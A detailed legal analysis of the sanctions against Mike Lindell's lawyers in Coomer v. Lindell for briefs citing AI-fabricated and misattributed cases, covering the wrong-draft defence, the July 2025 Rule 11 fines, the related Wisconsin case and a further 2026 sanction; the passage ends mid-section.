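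The lawyers made a related complaint on 28 April, when they asked Wang to postpone the trial, then set for 2 June, by 45 days. According to Law & Crime's *Mike Lindell's lawyers say judge's 'scathing' rebuke of their own AI blunder*, Kachouroff argued that answering the order had taken up most of a week and that the publicity could prejudice jurors. The article also says Wang accused the lawyers of "blind reliance" on AI, but her order does not use that phrase. The lawyers themselves wrote in their reply that she seemed to assume they had "blindly relied" on AI.

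Coomer (2025) replied in *Plaintiff's Response in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Amend Pretrial Order* that the defence had about fifty days before the hearing to notice the errors, and that Kachouroff "then blamed the Court for his own failures". This criticism is fair, although Coomer's lawyers had the brief for the same period and apparently missed the errors too. Coomer's lawyers also argued that lawyers who say their ability to represent a client is impaired should look at the rule on withdrawing from a case. Atkins (2025) reported in *MyPillow CEO Can't Delay Defamation Trial Over Atty AI Errors* on 14 May that Wang had refused to delay the trial.

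### Four versions of the brief

Wang could check for herself which draft was which. According to Law & Crime, she ordered the lawyers to hand over every version on a flash drive with its metadata, the names, dates and other details that a computer stores with a file. She also had data from the court's filing system, which showed the name of the PDF that DeMaster uploaded and of the Word document behind it. The table shows what she found. In the file names, "Opp to MIL" is short for "opposition to motion in limine", and "jd" is presumably Jennifer DeMaster.

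| Version | File name | Who had it | Errors Wang named | Court and plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed 24 February, 2:42 p.m. | 2025.02.24 Coomer Defs Opp to MIL(jd).docx | DeMaster, who sent it to Kachouroff | *Ginter*, *Perkins*, *Martinelli* | "District of Colorado"; "Mr. Coomer" |
| Emailed 24 February, 5:08 p.m. | 2025.02.24 Coomer Defs Opp to MIL (jd) (final revisions).docx | DeMaster, who sent it to Kachouroff with the Westlaw report | *Ginter*, *Perkins*, *Martinelli*, *Hoffman*, *Pure*, *Reaves* | "District of Colorado"; "Mr. Coomer" |
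| Filed 25 February | 2025.02.25 Coomer_Opp MIL.pdf, from a Word file with the 5:08 p.m. name plus "FINAL MIL" at the front | DeMaster, who filed it | All of the above, plus *Perrin*, *Hassan* and many others | "District of Colorado"; "Mr. Coomer" |
| "Correct" version, submitted 25 April | 2025.02.24 Coomer Defs Opp to MIL2 (jd) – copy | DeMaster; nothing shows that Kachouroff had it in February | *Perrin*, *Hassan*, *Pure*, *Reaves*; the three fabricated cases are gone | "District of Cite District"; "Dr. Coomer" |

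Wang compared the 5:08 p.m. draft with the filed brief and found them substantially the same. So DeMaster had filed the latest version that the two lawyers are known to have exchanged, not an early draft. She had sent it to Kachouroff the day before.

### Emails, edits and the Westlaw report

In the 2:42 p.m. email, DeMaster told Kachouroff that she had found and replaced "a few cases that were not accurate or properly cited". The lawyers were evidently worried about the citations, as they said, but the attached draft still cited *Perkins* and *Martinelli*, and so did the draft she sent at 5:08 p.m.

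Kachouroff swore that he had compared the Westlaw report with the brief, printed the drafts and closely reviewed the final version. The only document in the emails that fits this description is the 5:08 p.m. draft, which has the errors. Wang found no written message about edits between that email and the filing, and no sign that anyone had sent Kachouroff the "correct" version.

The phone calls explain part of this gap, since two people editing aloud have less need to email. But Kachouroff swore that he had reviewed the "correct" version several times before the April hearing, including on his way to the funeral of a relative who died on 27 March. He would have needed a copy of the finished text to do that, and neither lawyer said how he got one.

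The lawyers' chronology is also inconsistent. DeMaster declared that she created and edited the "copy" file on 25 February. But the reply says that the lawyers removed "troublesome citations" on 24 February, the day before the filing. If they did so before 5:08 p.m., the deletions should appear in the draft called "final revisions", and they do not. If they did so later that evening, they must have been working in some other file, because the copy did not exist yet. The remaining possibility is that they removed the citations on 25 February, after DeMaster had run the Westlaw report.

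The Westlaw report was the lawyers' best evidence that they had checked their citations, but Wang found that DeMaster had run it on the 5:08 p.m. draft. The only check they could document was therefore of a draft with three fabricated cases, which were still in the brief when DeMaster filed it the next day. Either the report did not flag them clearly or neither lawyer acted on it. The report was also no evidence that anyone had checked the "correct" version, which nobody is known to have run through Westlaw.

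### "District of Cite District"

In the "correct" version, the caption (the heading that names the court and the parties) reads "The United States District Court for the District of Cite District", apparently because someone forgot to fill in a template.

DeMaster said that just before filing, she spent six minutes changing the caption to Colorado and completing the certificate of service, the statement at the end that gives the date the other side received the document. She said she made these changes in the wrong file, so the right one still had its placeholder and no service date.

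Wang found it hard to see how the "correct" version could be the later one, because both drafts emailed on 24 February already said "District of Colorado". This is a serious problem for DeMaster's explanation, since the "final revisions" draft had no placeholder for her to correct on 25 February. If the "correct" version began as a copy of that draft, as she declared, it should have had the right court from the start. She might have pasted the text into a fresh template, which would explain the placeholder, but she didn't say so.

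The change from "Mr." to "Dr." Coomer is a weaker clue. DeMaster said she had changed the title after reviewing the pleadings, which is plausible. But at the April hearing, Kachouroff objected to calling the plaintiff "Dr. Coomer" because it would improperly bolster him in front of the jury. That would be a strange objection if he had repeatedly read a brief in which his own side used the title throughout, though a lawyer might use a title in a brief for the judge and still not want jurors to hear it.

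### The notes dated April

The lawyers also submitted a comparison of the filed and "correct" versions, with an appendix listing the changes. According to its heading, the changes were from the rough draft to a final version that was "worked on April 24 and completed on April 25", at about 4:10 p.m. Central time. If this is literally true, the lawyers produced the "correct" brief after Wang issued her order to show cause, and finished it the day they submitted it.

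Wang called the heading curious and assumed that the lawyers would blame a typing error. That explanation would be reasonable. The days in the heading match their account that they worked on the brief on 24 February and finished it on 25 February, and someone writing in late April could easily put the wrong month. The heading could also be a clumsy description of when they wrote the notes. But the reply says that they created the appendix on 21 April, which fits neither reading very well.

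### The errors that survived

The "correct" version still had at least four of the errors in the filed brief. Two of them, the false quotation from *Pure* and the unsupported citation of *Reaves*, were errors Wang had not mentioned at the hearing. That would be expected if someone had produced this version after the hearing by fixing the errors she asked about.

But the judge had discussed *Perrin* and *Hassan* at the hearing, and the errors in those citations survived too. A lawyer rewriting the brief in response would surely have corrected the citation to a Fourth Circuit case after she told him it was not from the Tenth. The surviving errors are therefore some evidence that the lawyers did not put the "correct" version together after the hearing, or at least did not do so carefully.

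The errors involving *Perrin* and *Hassan* seriously undercut the claim that the brief the lawyers meant to file was "thoroughly cite-checked." They also show that Kachouroff was wrong when he swore that it appeared to account for all of the issues Wang had raised. Even if Wang had accepted that DeMaster picked the wrong file, the intended brief would still have misquoted one case and wrongly described another as binding.

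### The two declarations

Kachouroff and DeMaster signed their declarations on the same day, and he wrote that he had reviewed hers and believed it was accurate. Kachouroff swore that he does not rely on AI to do legal research or find cases, and that neither lawyer had done so here. But DeMaster swore that Kachouroff had told her in February that some of the citations probably came from AI drafts and that he wanted them removed. Wang quoted both statements and found them inconsistent.

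They could be reconciled if Kachouroff doesn't regard using the cases that AI programs suggest to him as relying on AI for research, since he expects to check them afterwards. But that distinction matters only if he does check them, and he had told Wang at the hearing that he didn't.

His declaration is inconsistent on that subject too. He wrote that he always verifies citations before filing, and that this is why nobody had questioned his in 25 years of practice. Later in it, he acknowledged that he had not personally checked the citations in this brief and had relied on DeMaster. He defended this as normal teamwork. Wang answered that blindly relying on another lawyer can improperly delegate a duty that Rule 11 places on the person who signs.

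In her July ruling, the federal judge in Colorado was not persuaded that the lawyers had filed the wrong draft, "given the contradictory statements and the lack of corroborating evidence". She found that both lawyers had violated Rule 11 and fined them $3,000 each. She did not find that they had invented the "correct" version or lied to her under oath.

### The corrections in *Pelishek v. City of Sheboygan*

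Kachouroff had also told Wang that the brief was "a clear deviation from what my practice has been". Five days after he swore to this, he and DeMaster filed two notices of errata correcting similar errors in a federal suit in Wisconsin, where they represented Chad Pelishek against the city of Sheboygan. One dealt with a quotation about "falsified government records affecting taxpayer funds" that does not appear in the case they had cited for it, *Swetlik v. Crawford*. The other removed two fabricated citations, *Bohannan* and *Gomez*. Wang found the notices and used them to reject Kachouroff's claim that the Colorado brief was an exception.

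Kachouroff told the ABA Journal that he had reviewed the briefs in all his other cases after learning of the Colorado errors, and that he shouldn't be faulted for correcting mistakes. He is right about the corrections, since a lawyer's duty of candour requires them. Wang, however, objected to what they revealed about his practice.

In the Wisconsin case, Magistrate Judge William Duffin refused on 23 July 2025 to grant Pelishek summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Many pages of his decision covered misstatements of law and fact by Pelishek's lawyers. He ordered the two lawyers to explain why he should not sanction them, possibly by dismissing the suit. The city wanted a dismissal, but Duffin decided that this would be too harsh in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin's *Order* (2025), issued on 18 September. He instead fined DeMaster $4,000 and Kachouroff $500,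 with Kachouroff's firm jointly liable for his fine.

Unlike Wang, Duffin argued that the wrong-draft account, which was meant to excuse the lawyers in Colorado, made their conduct in Wisconsin look worse. If the account was true, both lawyers knew by 25 February 2025 that AI had put false cases into their work, because they had found and removed them. Yet they filed a brief in *Pelishek* a week later and another more than a month later, apparently without verifying all the citations in either.

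In Colorado, Kachouroff called DeMaster "diligent, thorough, and highly professional" and said that they shared responsibility as a team. In Wisconsin, he blamed her for all the errors and said that he had no role in drafting the papers. She attributed the errors to her inexperience. Duffin accepted that the misstatements had started with her and were probably not deliberate.

If that is right, *Pelishek* is better evidence of DeMaster's habits than of Kachouroff's, and Wang's use of it against his claim about his own practice is a little less convincing. It is also harder to tell which lawyer put the fabricated cases in the Colorado brief, because DeMaster pointed to Kachouroff's AI drafts in her declaration but was the source of similar errors in Wisconsin.

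Kachouroff's $500 fine was for later signing and filing the corrected Wisconsin briefs after what he called "a brief gloss" to make sure that the cases existed. Other misrepresentations remained, and Duffin thought it inexcusable to correct some errors in a brief without reviewing every citation in it. DeMaster said that she had used Quick Check, a Westlaw tool for checking citations, and that it had missed false quotations and even a nonexistent case. Duffin would have counted this in her favour if she had then checked all the citations by hand. Quick Check's failures may help to explain why the Westlaw report in Colorado missed *Perkins*, though neither lawyer has said that it was the same tool.

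### Kachouroff's public defence

Kachouroff stood by his account after Wang fined him. "There but for the grace of God go I," he told the ABA Journal in July, describing how other lawyers might see it. He said that DeMaster had saved a document under the wrong name and then filed a draft by mistake. He denied being defiant at the hearing and said he had been shocked. A recess would have let him call DeMaster and find out what had happened. It was reasonable to want one, but it probably would not have changed the outcome, because Wang rejected the explanation DeMaster gave him when he did call.

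He said the lawyers had obviously checked their citations, because they had given Wang the Westlaw report. This doesn't rebut her finding that the report belonged to a draft containing fabricated cases.

He also said he had no copy of the brief that should have been filed, because he doesn't keep old documents. He typically starts a new pleading from one he has already filed. This might explain why he could not produce the "correct" version himself, but it is harder to reconcile with his sworn statement that he had reviewed that version repeatedly before the hearing, most recently no more than a few weeks before Wang asked for it.

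His most interesting claim was that DeMaster had turned over handwritten edits showing that the lawyers had completely reworked the brief. Notes like these could be the best evidence for their account, particularly if something on the pages tied them to February. Wang did not mention them in her ruling, and the April reply does not list them among its exhibits. In her declaration, DeMaster describes changes made in a Word file and does not mention writing on paper. The lawyers later submitted more material and certified that the record was complete, so Wang may have seen the notes and given them no weight. Wang's remark that the record had no written communication about later edits would still be accurate if DeMaster had kept the notes to herself.

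The files might show when the "correct" version was made. DeMaster submitted screenshots of the two documents' properties, and the lawyers said these showed no changes to the "correct" one after 25 February. Screenshots are weak evidence, because the dates they show depend on the computer's clock and can change when someone copies the file. Wang also had the electronic files, but her ruling did not discuss their creation and editing dates or mention any forensic examination.

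The emails show that both lawyers had a draft with three fabricated cases on the evening before the filing, and the court's copy shows that they filed nearly the same text. It is still unknown whether the "correct" version existed that day. DeMaster may have had an edited copy that neither lawyer had finished. That would explain the missing service date, the leftover errors and perhaps the placeholder in the caption, but not how Kachouroff could swear that he had closely reviewed the final version.

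## The $3,000 fines of July 2025

After Wang rejected the wrong-draft explanation, the rest of the case was fairly ordinary Rule 11 law, which took up only about three of her order's 20 pages. She made the order to show cause "absolute", a formal way of saying that the lawyers had given no good reason why they should not be penalized.

### Why the brief violated Rule 11

Wang treated AI-fabricated citations like any other false citations. In her July order for the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, she cited other federal trial courts that had applied Rule 11 to false citations. In one case, *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services*, a federal court in Mississippi applied the rule in April 2025 to a plaintiff who had put false citations in his complaint and later filings.

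The fabricated citations were the easiest to judge, because a fake case is not existing law. *Hassan* and *Pure* were harder, because both are real decisions that a lawyer could properly have cited for something. Wang found that the lawyers "were not reasonable in certifying" the brief's legal contentions, but she did not specify which defects broke the rule. She also left open whether she would have fined anyone for a single misattribution, a question that came up in 2026.

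Kachouroff's reliance on DeMaster to check the citations did not help him. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a lawyer who signs a paper certifies that he has personally applied his own judgment to it, and can't leave that to a trusted subordinate or a partner. Wang wrote more cautiously that such reliance "can be" improper. DeMaster could not leave the checking to Kachouroff either, because she had signed the brief too and, by her own account, knew that some of the citations in the drafts had probably come from AI.

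Wang did not have to find that anyone meant to deceive her. She quoted *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx* (1990), in which the Supreme Court called filing papers "without taking the necessary care in their preparation" an abuse in itself. NPR reported that she had "called out Kachouroff for not being honest", citing her remark that he admitted using AI only when she asked him directly, but that remark comes from her April order. In July she wrote about contradictory statements and missing corroboration, and she based the violation on carelessness.

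The lawyers probably had their best legal argument on this point. A party seeking Rule 11 sanctions must first show its motion to the opposing lawyer and wait 21 days, and the lawyer can avoid sanctions by withdrawing the challenged filing in that time. A judge who acts on her own does not have to offer that chance. For that reason, the federal appeals court in New York requires judges under it to find bad faith before they punish a lawyer on their own initiative, and the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* did find it. Other appeals courts have required only unreasonable conduct. The New York court's rule did not bind Wang, and she did not discuss it. Even under that rule, the lawyers might have lost, since both had reason to distrust the citations before they signed.

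### Who had to pay

Wang ordered two payments, both due to the court's registry by 4 August 2025, four weeks after the order:

- $3,000 from Kachouroff and his firm, McSweeney Cynkar & Kachouroff, "jointly and severally", so the court could collect the whole sum from either of them, but only once;
- $3,000 from DeMaster alone.

Most reports, including The Colorado Sun's, describe the fines as $3,000 each, which is correct for the two lawyers but leaves out the firm. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, gives "$6K", the sum of the two fines.

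The firm was liable because Rule 11 makes a law firm share responsibility for violations by its partners and employees unless the circumstances are exceptional. The Supreme Court held in *Pavelic* that an earlier version of the rule applied only to the individual who signed, but a 1993 revision extended it to the firm.

Coomer received none of the money, although his lawyers had spent time answering a brief that relied on invented cases. Under Rule 11, a judge acting on her own can order a penalty paid to the court, but she can award legal fees to the other side only if it requested sanctions. Coomer's lawyers, who had apparently missed the false citations, had not requested them.

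Wang had threatened a bar referral in her April order, but the July order did not contain one, and she did not explain why. Her directions at the end of the July order cover only the fines, although the word "absolute" could suggest that everything threatened in April now took effect. She also asked in March 2026 why she should not refer the same two lawyers, which would make little sense if she had already done so. The bar authorities could open an inquiry without her referral, because anyone can complain to them about a lawyer.

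### Why Lindell and his companies were spared

Rule 11 lets a judge sanction a party as well as its lawyers if the party is responsible for the violation, and Wang's April order had put Lindell, FrankSpeech and MyPillow on notice. In July she declined in a single sentence to sanction any of the three, citing Kachouroff's sworn statement that he had never told his clients about the AI tools he used.

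This reason is sensible but incomplete. Lindell could have known about the AI without knowing that *Perkins* was fake, since clients don't normally check their lawyers' citations. A client who knew nothing about AI could also have pressed his lawyers to file without checking. Wang had only Kachouroff's word for what he had told his clients, though Kachouroff had no obvious motive to lie, because the statement protected them and not him.

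She had a stronger reason available in part (c)(5)(A) of Rule 11, which forbids a judge to fine a party who has a lawyer for violating part (b)(2), the requirement that legal contentions rest on existing law. The rule treats legal argument as the lawyer's job. Wang found that the lawyers had violated only part (b)(2), so under Rule 11 she could not have fined Lindell or his companies even if they had known about the AI. She could still have imposed a nonmonetary sanction on them, and a judge can fine a client under other parts of the rule, for example over false factual claims.

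Wang did not mention this limit in July. She does not seem to have considered it in March 2026 either, when she proposed a joint $5,000 fine on FrankSpeech and the two lawyers over the citation in the August 2025 brief. In that order, she relied on the general sentence that allows sanctions on "any attorney, law firm, or party". That sentence is subject to the limit in (c)(5)(A), and a wrongly attributed case looks like a (b)(2) problem.

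### How Wang arrived at $3,000

Wang took her standard from *White v. General Motors*, a binding 1990 decision of the Tenth Circuit. Under *White*, the main purpose of Rule 11 sanctions is to deter future abuse, and the others are to punish present abuse, compensate victims and keep the court's caseload manageable. A judge must choose the least severe sanction that is adequate, and Wang wrote that $3,000 for each lawyer was the least that would "deter and punish" them.

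Under *White*, judges must also consider what the lawyer can afford, and may weigh factors such as experience, past conduct, the seriousness of the violation and any bad faith. Wang did not discuss these factors when she set the fine, so the order doesn't show how much, if anything, the Wisconsin corrections or the doubtful explanation added to it. She looked instead at what other judges had done in three similar cases.

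The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued the airline in New York, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT for research. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, describes it as the first high-profile incident of its kind in the federal courts and says the brief cited seven nonexistent cases. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, whose citation led to a different case, as the one for *Perkins* did. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, the judge ordered copies, and the passenger's lawyers gave him texts that ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote in June 2023 that the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem early.

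*Wadsworth v. Walmart* is the most similar to the Denver case. In that Wyoming suit, a family blamed a hoverboard for a fire, and the false citations were also in a filing about motions in limine. Eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. The lawyer who drafted the filing had used his firm's own AI program, and two colleagues had let their signatures be added without reading it. All three admitted what had happened, withdrew the filing and paid the other side's costs of answering it.

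In *Mid Central Operating Engineers Health and Welfare Fund v. HoosierVac*, an Indiana case, one lawyer filed three briefs with AI-generated citations. A magistrate judge recommended a fine of $15,000 ($5,000 per brief), and the district judge reduced it to $6,000 in May 2025.

| Case | False citations in | Fines | Total per brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | One brief | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm | $5,000 |
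| *Wadsworth* (2025) | One filing | $3,000 for the drafter, $1,000 for each of the two other signers | $5,000 |
| *HoosierVac* (2025) | Three briefs | $6,000 for one lawyer | $2,000 |
| *Coomer* (2025) | One brief | $3,000 for Kachouroff and his firm, $3,000 for DeMaster | $6,000 |

Wang gave each of these cases a few words, and mentioned only the drafter's fine in *Wadsworth*. The omission matters because the Wyoming judge fined the lawyers who only signed the document a third as much as the one who wrote it, while Wang fined both lawyers in *Coomer* as much as the drafter. She had some justification, since both said they had worked on the brief in detail, unlike the two Wyoming signers, and she couldn't tell which of them had put the false cases in. In *Pelishek*, where the judge thought he could tell, DeMaster paid eight times as much as Kachouroff.

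The Wyoming judge also withdrew the drafter's permission to appear in that case. Wang did not remove Kachouroff or DeMaster from Coomer v. Lindell, where the trial was over by July.

### Whether the amount was fair

Maura Grossman, who teaches computer science at the University of Waterloo and law at York University in Canada, told NPR that the fines were "reasonably light". She thought the errors were egregious and that Kachouroff and DeMaster were sophisticated enough to know better. She also advised lawyers caught making such errors to admit them quickly, because judges tend to be harsher on those who don't.

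The comparison with *Wadsworth* gives her view some support. The Wyoming lawyers admitted their errors and paid the other side's costs. Wang did not believe Kachouroff and DeMaster's explanation and called their tone defiant, and they had made similar errors in Wisconsin. Yet neither paid more than the Wyoming drafter, so it is hard to see in these two cases that candour reduces a fine. Wang's fines were still the highest of the four when added up for a single brief.

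Kachouroff thought even $3,000 was too much. He told the ABA Journal that if any penalty stood, it should be no more than an admonishment, because anyone could have filed the wrong document by mistake. Rule 11 allows a judge to reprimand a lawyer without a fine, and that would have been reasonable if Kachouroff had uploaded the wrong file and had a clean version ready. But Wang did not accept his explanation, and the version Kachouroff called correct had at least four of the same errors, so his argument is weak even if he did file the wrong document.

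Later appeals court decisions suggest that $3,000 was not unusual. In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit fined Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer suing Frontier Airlines on her own behalf, $1,000 for a brief that cited several nonexistent cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). She had admitted using AI. The court also sent its decision to Maryland's disciplinary authorities, which may well worry a lawyer more than the fine. The Fifth Circuit ordered another lawyer, Heather Hersh, to pay $2,500, partly because she had not been forthcoming when it asked for an explanation. Some trial judges have imposed far larger fines.

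Wang's standard was what would deter these lawyers and others like them. Earlier fines show only what other judges had guessed would work, so they don't settle whether $3,000 was enough. For a lawyer in private practice, the sum may be less than the fee for the brief. The published order and the news coverage that followed probably hurt both lawyers more than the fine did, but Wang did not say whether she had considered that.

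### The appeal Kachouroff promised

In July 2025 Kachouroff told the ABA Journal that he would appeal the sanction. There is no sign that he did, or that any court has reduced or overturned the fines. In her March 2026 order for the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, Wang treated the fines as still in force. She complained that they had had little effect on the lawyers, but did not complain that anyone had failed to pay.

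His silence in the months after July 2025 would prove little by itself, because the post-trial motions were pending until 25 March 2026 and a lawyer could sensibly wait for the end of the case before challenging a fine imposed during it. Lindell and FrankSpeech appealed after that. Law & Crime's *Must be reversed for several reasons* reports that they filed their opening brief with the Tenth Circuit just over a year after the trial, asking the court to throw out the verdict. The article mentions no challenge to the fines. The lawyers would have had to bring one themselves, because Wang had not fined their clients.

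An appeal would have been difficult in any case, because appeals courts defer to trial judges on Rule 11 sanctions and reverse them only for an abuse of discretion. An appeal on the bad-faith question might have had a better chance because that question was a legal one, but it would have cost far more than $3,000 to argue.

### Whether the brief affected the trial

The threat of sanctions did not delay the trial. When the defence asked for 45 more days, Kachouroff wrote that the threat had "impaired counsel's ability to zealously represent Defendants", according to Law & Crime. Coomer replied that the extra time would achieve nothing, since any disciplinary proceedings would last much longer than 45 days. His lawyers added that Kachouroff had agreed to the trial date the previous October and that the defendants could still hire a lawyer in Colorado. Wang found that neither the threat of discipline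 nor the media attention justified a delay, Atkins reported.

The trial apparently began on 2 June as planned. The calendar of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2025) lists 9 June as its sixth day, with Kachouroff and DeMaster both appearing for the defence. They therefore tried the whole case without knowing whether Wang would fine them or report them to the bar. Nobody has pointed to anything in the trial that went wrong because of this, though it must have distracted them, and Lindell might reasonably have wanted lawyers who could concentrate on his case.

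The brief could have hurt the defence more directly by leading Wang to rule against it on evidence. She had good reason to distrust the authorities the lawyers gave her. She did reject Kachouroff's request, which he had argued at the April hearing, that Coomer's side not call their client "Dr. Coomer" before the jury. But the request failed because he had no case to support it, not because he cited a false one. To show that the false citations changed a ruling, the defence would have to identify evidence that Wang excluded but would have admitted if the brief had been properly researched.

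Lindell and FrankSpeech do not seem to have challenged the verdict on the basis of the brief. Their post-trial motion argued that Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what others post, gave FrankSpeech immunity. It also disputed the proof of economic damages, Lindell's liability for defamation, and FrankSpeech's liability for defamation. That type of motion tests whether the evidence at trial supports the verdict, so it was not suited to complaints about evidence the jury never saw. They could raise those complaints on appeal, but the appeal arguments that Law & Crime describes are about immunity and whether Coomer proved actual malice. Blaming the brief would also be difficult because courts generally hold clients to their lawyers' mistakes and leave them to sue the lawyers.

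Kachouroff had also worried that publicity about the brief would prejudice the jurors. The same Law & Crime article comes close to linking the brief to the verdict when it reports that jurors found Lindell and FrankSpeech liable "after" the defence submitted its error-filled filing. The filing did come first, but jurors who wanted to punish the defence for its lawyers' conduct would probably not have cleared MyPillow completely and awarded Coomer less than 4% of what he had asked for.

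## The second citation error and the $5,000 fine of May 2026

Kachouroff and DeMaster kept working for Lindell after Wang fined them on 7 July 2025. A week later they asked her to overturn the verdict, as Kelley reported in *Mike Lindell Lawyers Ask Court to Overturn Jury's Defamation Verdict*. Coomer, meanwhile, asked her to increase the punitive damages against FrankSpeech. Kachouroff filed the brief opposing this, which DeMaster also signed. *Coomer v. Lindell et al*, a list by the legal news service Law360 of its stories on the case, dates the filing to 6 August 2025.

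The only citation in the first paragraph of the new brief was wrong. The two lawyers had good reason to check this brief carefully, because their fines had fallen due two days earlier. On 23 July the judge in their Wisconsin case, *Pelishek*, had also ordered them to explain a long series of misstatements there.

### What Coomer was asking for

Colorado law lets a judge raise punitive damages to as much as three times the actual damages. The plaintiff must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant wilfully kept up the same conduct while the case was pending, or wilfully did something else that made the plaintiff's losses worse.

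Coomer wanted another $4.4 million, according to Law360, which appears to be the legal maximum. By Westword's figures the jury had awarded $1,865,500 against FrankSpeech. Without the $300,000 in punitive damages, that leaves actual damages of $1,565,500. Three times this is $4,696,500, or about $4.4 million more than the punitive award the jury had made. (The match is also a reason to trust Westword's figures over the other reports of how the verdict was divided.)

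The lawyers disputed Coomer's facts, but they first argued that a judge who increased the award would violate the Seventh Amendment, which protects jury trials in federal civil cases. They cited *Capital Solutions v. Konica Minolta*, 695 F. Supp. 2d 1149, which they labeled "10th Cir. 2010", and wrote in the same sentence that the Tenth Circuit had "recognized" the principle.

### The wrong court

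*Capital Solutions* is a real case, and the cited volume and page number are correct. But the federal trial court for Kansas decided it, and nobody appealed the decision to the Tenth Circuit. Although Kansas and Colorado are both in the Tenth Circuit, the Kansas court's ruling did not bind Wang.

This misattribution was easier to spot than those of *Ginter* and *Hassan* in the February 2025 brief because "F. Supp. 2d" and "10th Cir." contradict each other within the citation.

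The cited case is real, although the Gazette's *Federal judge proposes sanctions against Mike Lindell’s lawyers for continued fake citations* (2026) reported on 1 April that it "did not exist". The same article quotes Wang's remark that the lawyers had misattributed a district court case. A week earlier, Reason's *Possible $5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* had reprinted her full explanation, including the correct citation. The lawyers had repeated one of their earlier mistakes, though not the worst one, and Wang did not identify any invented cases in the August 2025 brief.

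### The wrong part of the Seventh Amendment

The lawyers also misdescribed what the Kansas court had decided. The Seventh Amendment has two parts that bear on this:

- The jury-trial clause preserves the right to have a jury decide certain civil suits. It concerns who makes the decision in the first place.
- The Reexamination Clause forbids federal courts to re-examine a "fact tried by a jury", except in the ways the common law allowed. It concerns what judges may do after the jury has decided.

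Under a Kansas statute, the jury decided whether to allow punitive damages, and the judge then set the amount in a separate proceeding. Before the trial in *Capital Solutions*, the court held that the jury-trial clause entitled the plaintiff to have the jury set the amount as well. There was no verdict yet, so the court had no jury finding to protect, and it expressly declined to rely on the Reexamination Clause.

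Kachouroff and DeMaster cited the case to support their claim that a jury's punitive damages figure is "entitled to finality" under the Reexamination Clause. But a rule that the jury must choose the figure does not by itself settle whether a judge may change it later.

The Supreme Court had also rejected the premise of their argument. In *Cooper Industries v. Leatherman Tool Group* (2001), it held that the size of a punitive award is "not really a 'fact' 'tried' by the jury". Jurors use the evidence to determine how much money a plaintiff lost, but deciding how heavily to punish the defendant is closer to a moral judgment. If the amount isn't a fact, a judge can review it without re-examining one, so the Reexamination Clause doesn't prevent the review. The Kansas court discussed *Cooper Industries* in *Capital Solutions*, so a lawyer who read the opinion would have come across the problem.

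*Cooper Industries* leaves room to object to what Coomer wanted, because it concerned judges reviewing an award that a defendant called excessive, while Coomer wanted a judge to increase one. The lawyers could have accurately described *Capital Solutions* as a persuasive ruling that the amount is for the jury, and argued that a judge who adds millions to the jury's figure takes over its job. Wang might have rejected that argument, but it would have been a respectable one under the jury-trial clause, and she would have had no reason to fine anyone for making it.

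### The order of 25 March 2026

Nobody corrected the citation for more than seven months. Neither side had asked to file a reply, so Coomer's lawyers had no further brief in which to point out the error. Wang apparently found this one herself too.

Wang, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, dealt with the second citation error at the end of her 29-page order on both sides' post-trial motions. FrankSpeech won on the punitive damages. Coomer had pointed to three statements about him that Lindell and others made after he sued, but the jury had considered all three and held no defendant liable for them. Wang thought that punishing lawful speech because similar statements turned out to be unlawful would discourage people from talking about the subject of a defamation suit at all.

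Coomer also complained about Lindell's behaviour during the litigation, including a combative deposition (sworn questioning before trial), public attacks on Coomer's lawyers, and an apparent breach of Wang's rules on courtroom technology. Wang found no proof that any of this had added to Coomer's losses, and she considered the jury's $300,000 enough to punish and deter FrankSpeech.

Because Coomer's request failed on these grounds, Wang did not have to decide the constitutional question. She noted only that she was not adopting FrankSpeech's position on the Reexamination Clause. The citation that got the lawyers into trouble therefore did not affect the outcome, and their client did not need the argument it supported. That does not excuse the error, because Rule 11 also applies to briefs on the winning side.

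Wang then ordered Kachouroff, DeMaster and FrankSpeech to show cause by 8 April why she should not fine them $5,000, for which all three would be jointly liable. She called this a "graduated" amount, meaning a step up from the first fines. Those fines had punished, among other things, "this exact type of error", and she wrote that they seemed to have had "little, if any, remedial impact". She also asked why she should not refer Kachouroff to the Virginia bar and DeMaster to the Wisconsin bar. She did not accuse them of using AI again. Citing the Tenth Circuit's recent decision in *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, she wrote that lawyers must check the authorities they cite whether or not they use AI.

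Wang had let DeMaster withdraw from the case in December 2025, but wrote in a footnote that the withdrawal was "of no moment" because DeMaster had signed the brief and Rule 11 applies to conduct at the time of filing. Otherwise, a lawyer could avoid a penalty by withdrawing before the judge noticed the problem.

### Kachouroff's defence

Wang issued her decision on 7 May 2026. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who writes about free speech and libel, published long extracts from it in the Reason article *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell*. The extracts show how Kachouroff defended himself.

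He conceded a "real error" in both naming the court and describing the holding, and said he did not know how it had happened. He said he had checked the citations and had used no generative AI except Westlaw, which he used only for legal research. He argued that the mistake was too minor to deserve a penalty, because the Kansas court had discussed relevant Tenth Circuit precedent and the principle he cited the case for was "good law". At worst, he argued, he had described the case's procedural posture (the stage it had reached) imprecisely.

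This was a better response than the one he gave in 2025. He admitted the error and did not blame a wrong draft, a co-counsel or the judge. But he still maintained that *Capital Solutions* supported his point, even though Wang had explained in March why it did not and had cited *Cooper Industries*. "That is simply not true," she wrote. The stage of the case also mattered, because the constitutional question in Kansas was whether a jury had to set the amount in the first place.

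His claim that the error was minor would have been more persuasive if he had got only the court wrong. But he also misstated what the court had held, and changing "10th Cir." to "D. Kan." would not have corrected that.

### Why Wang suspected AI

Wang wrote that she had "a significant amount of skepticism" that human error alone was to blame. She gave several reasons, some stronger than others.

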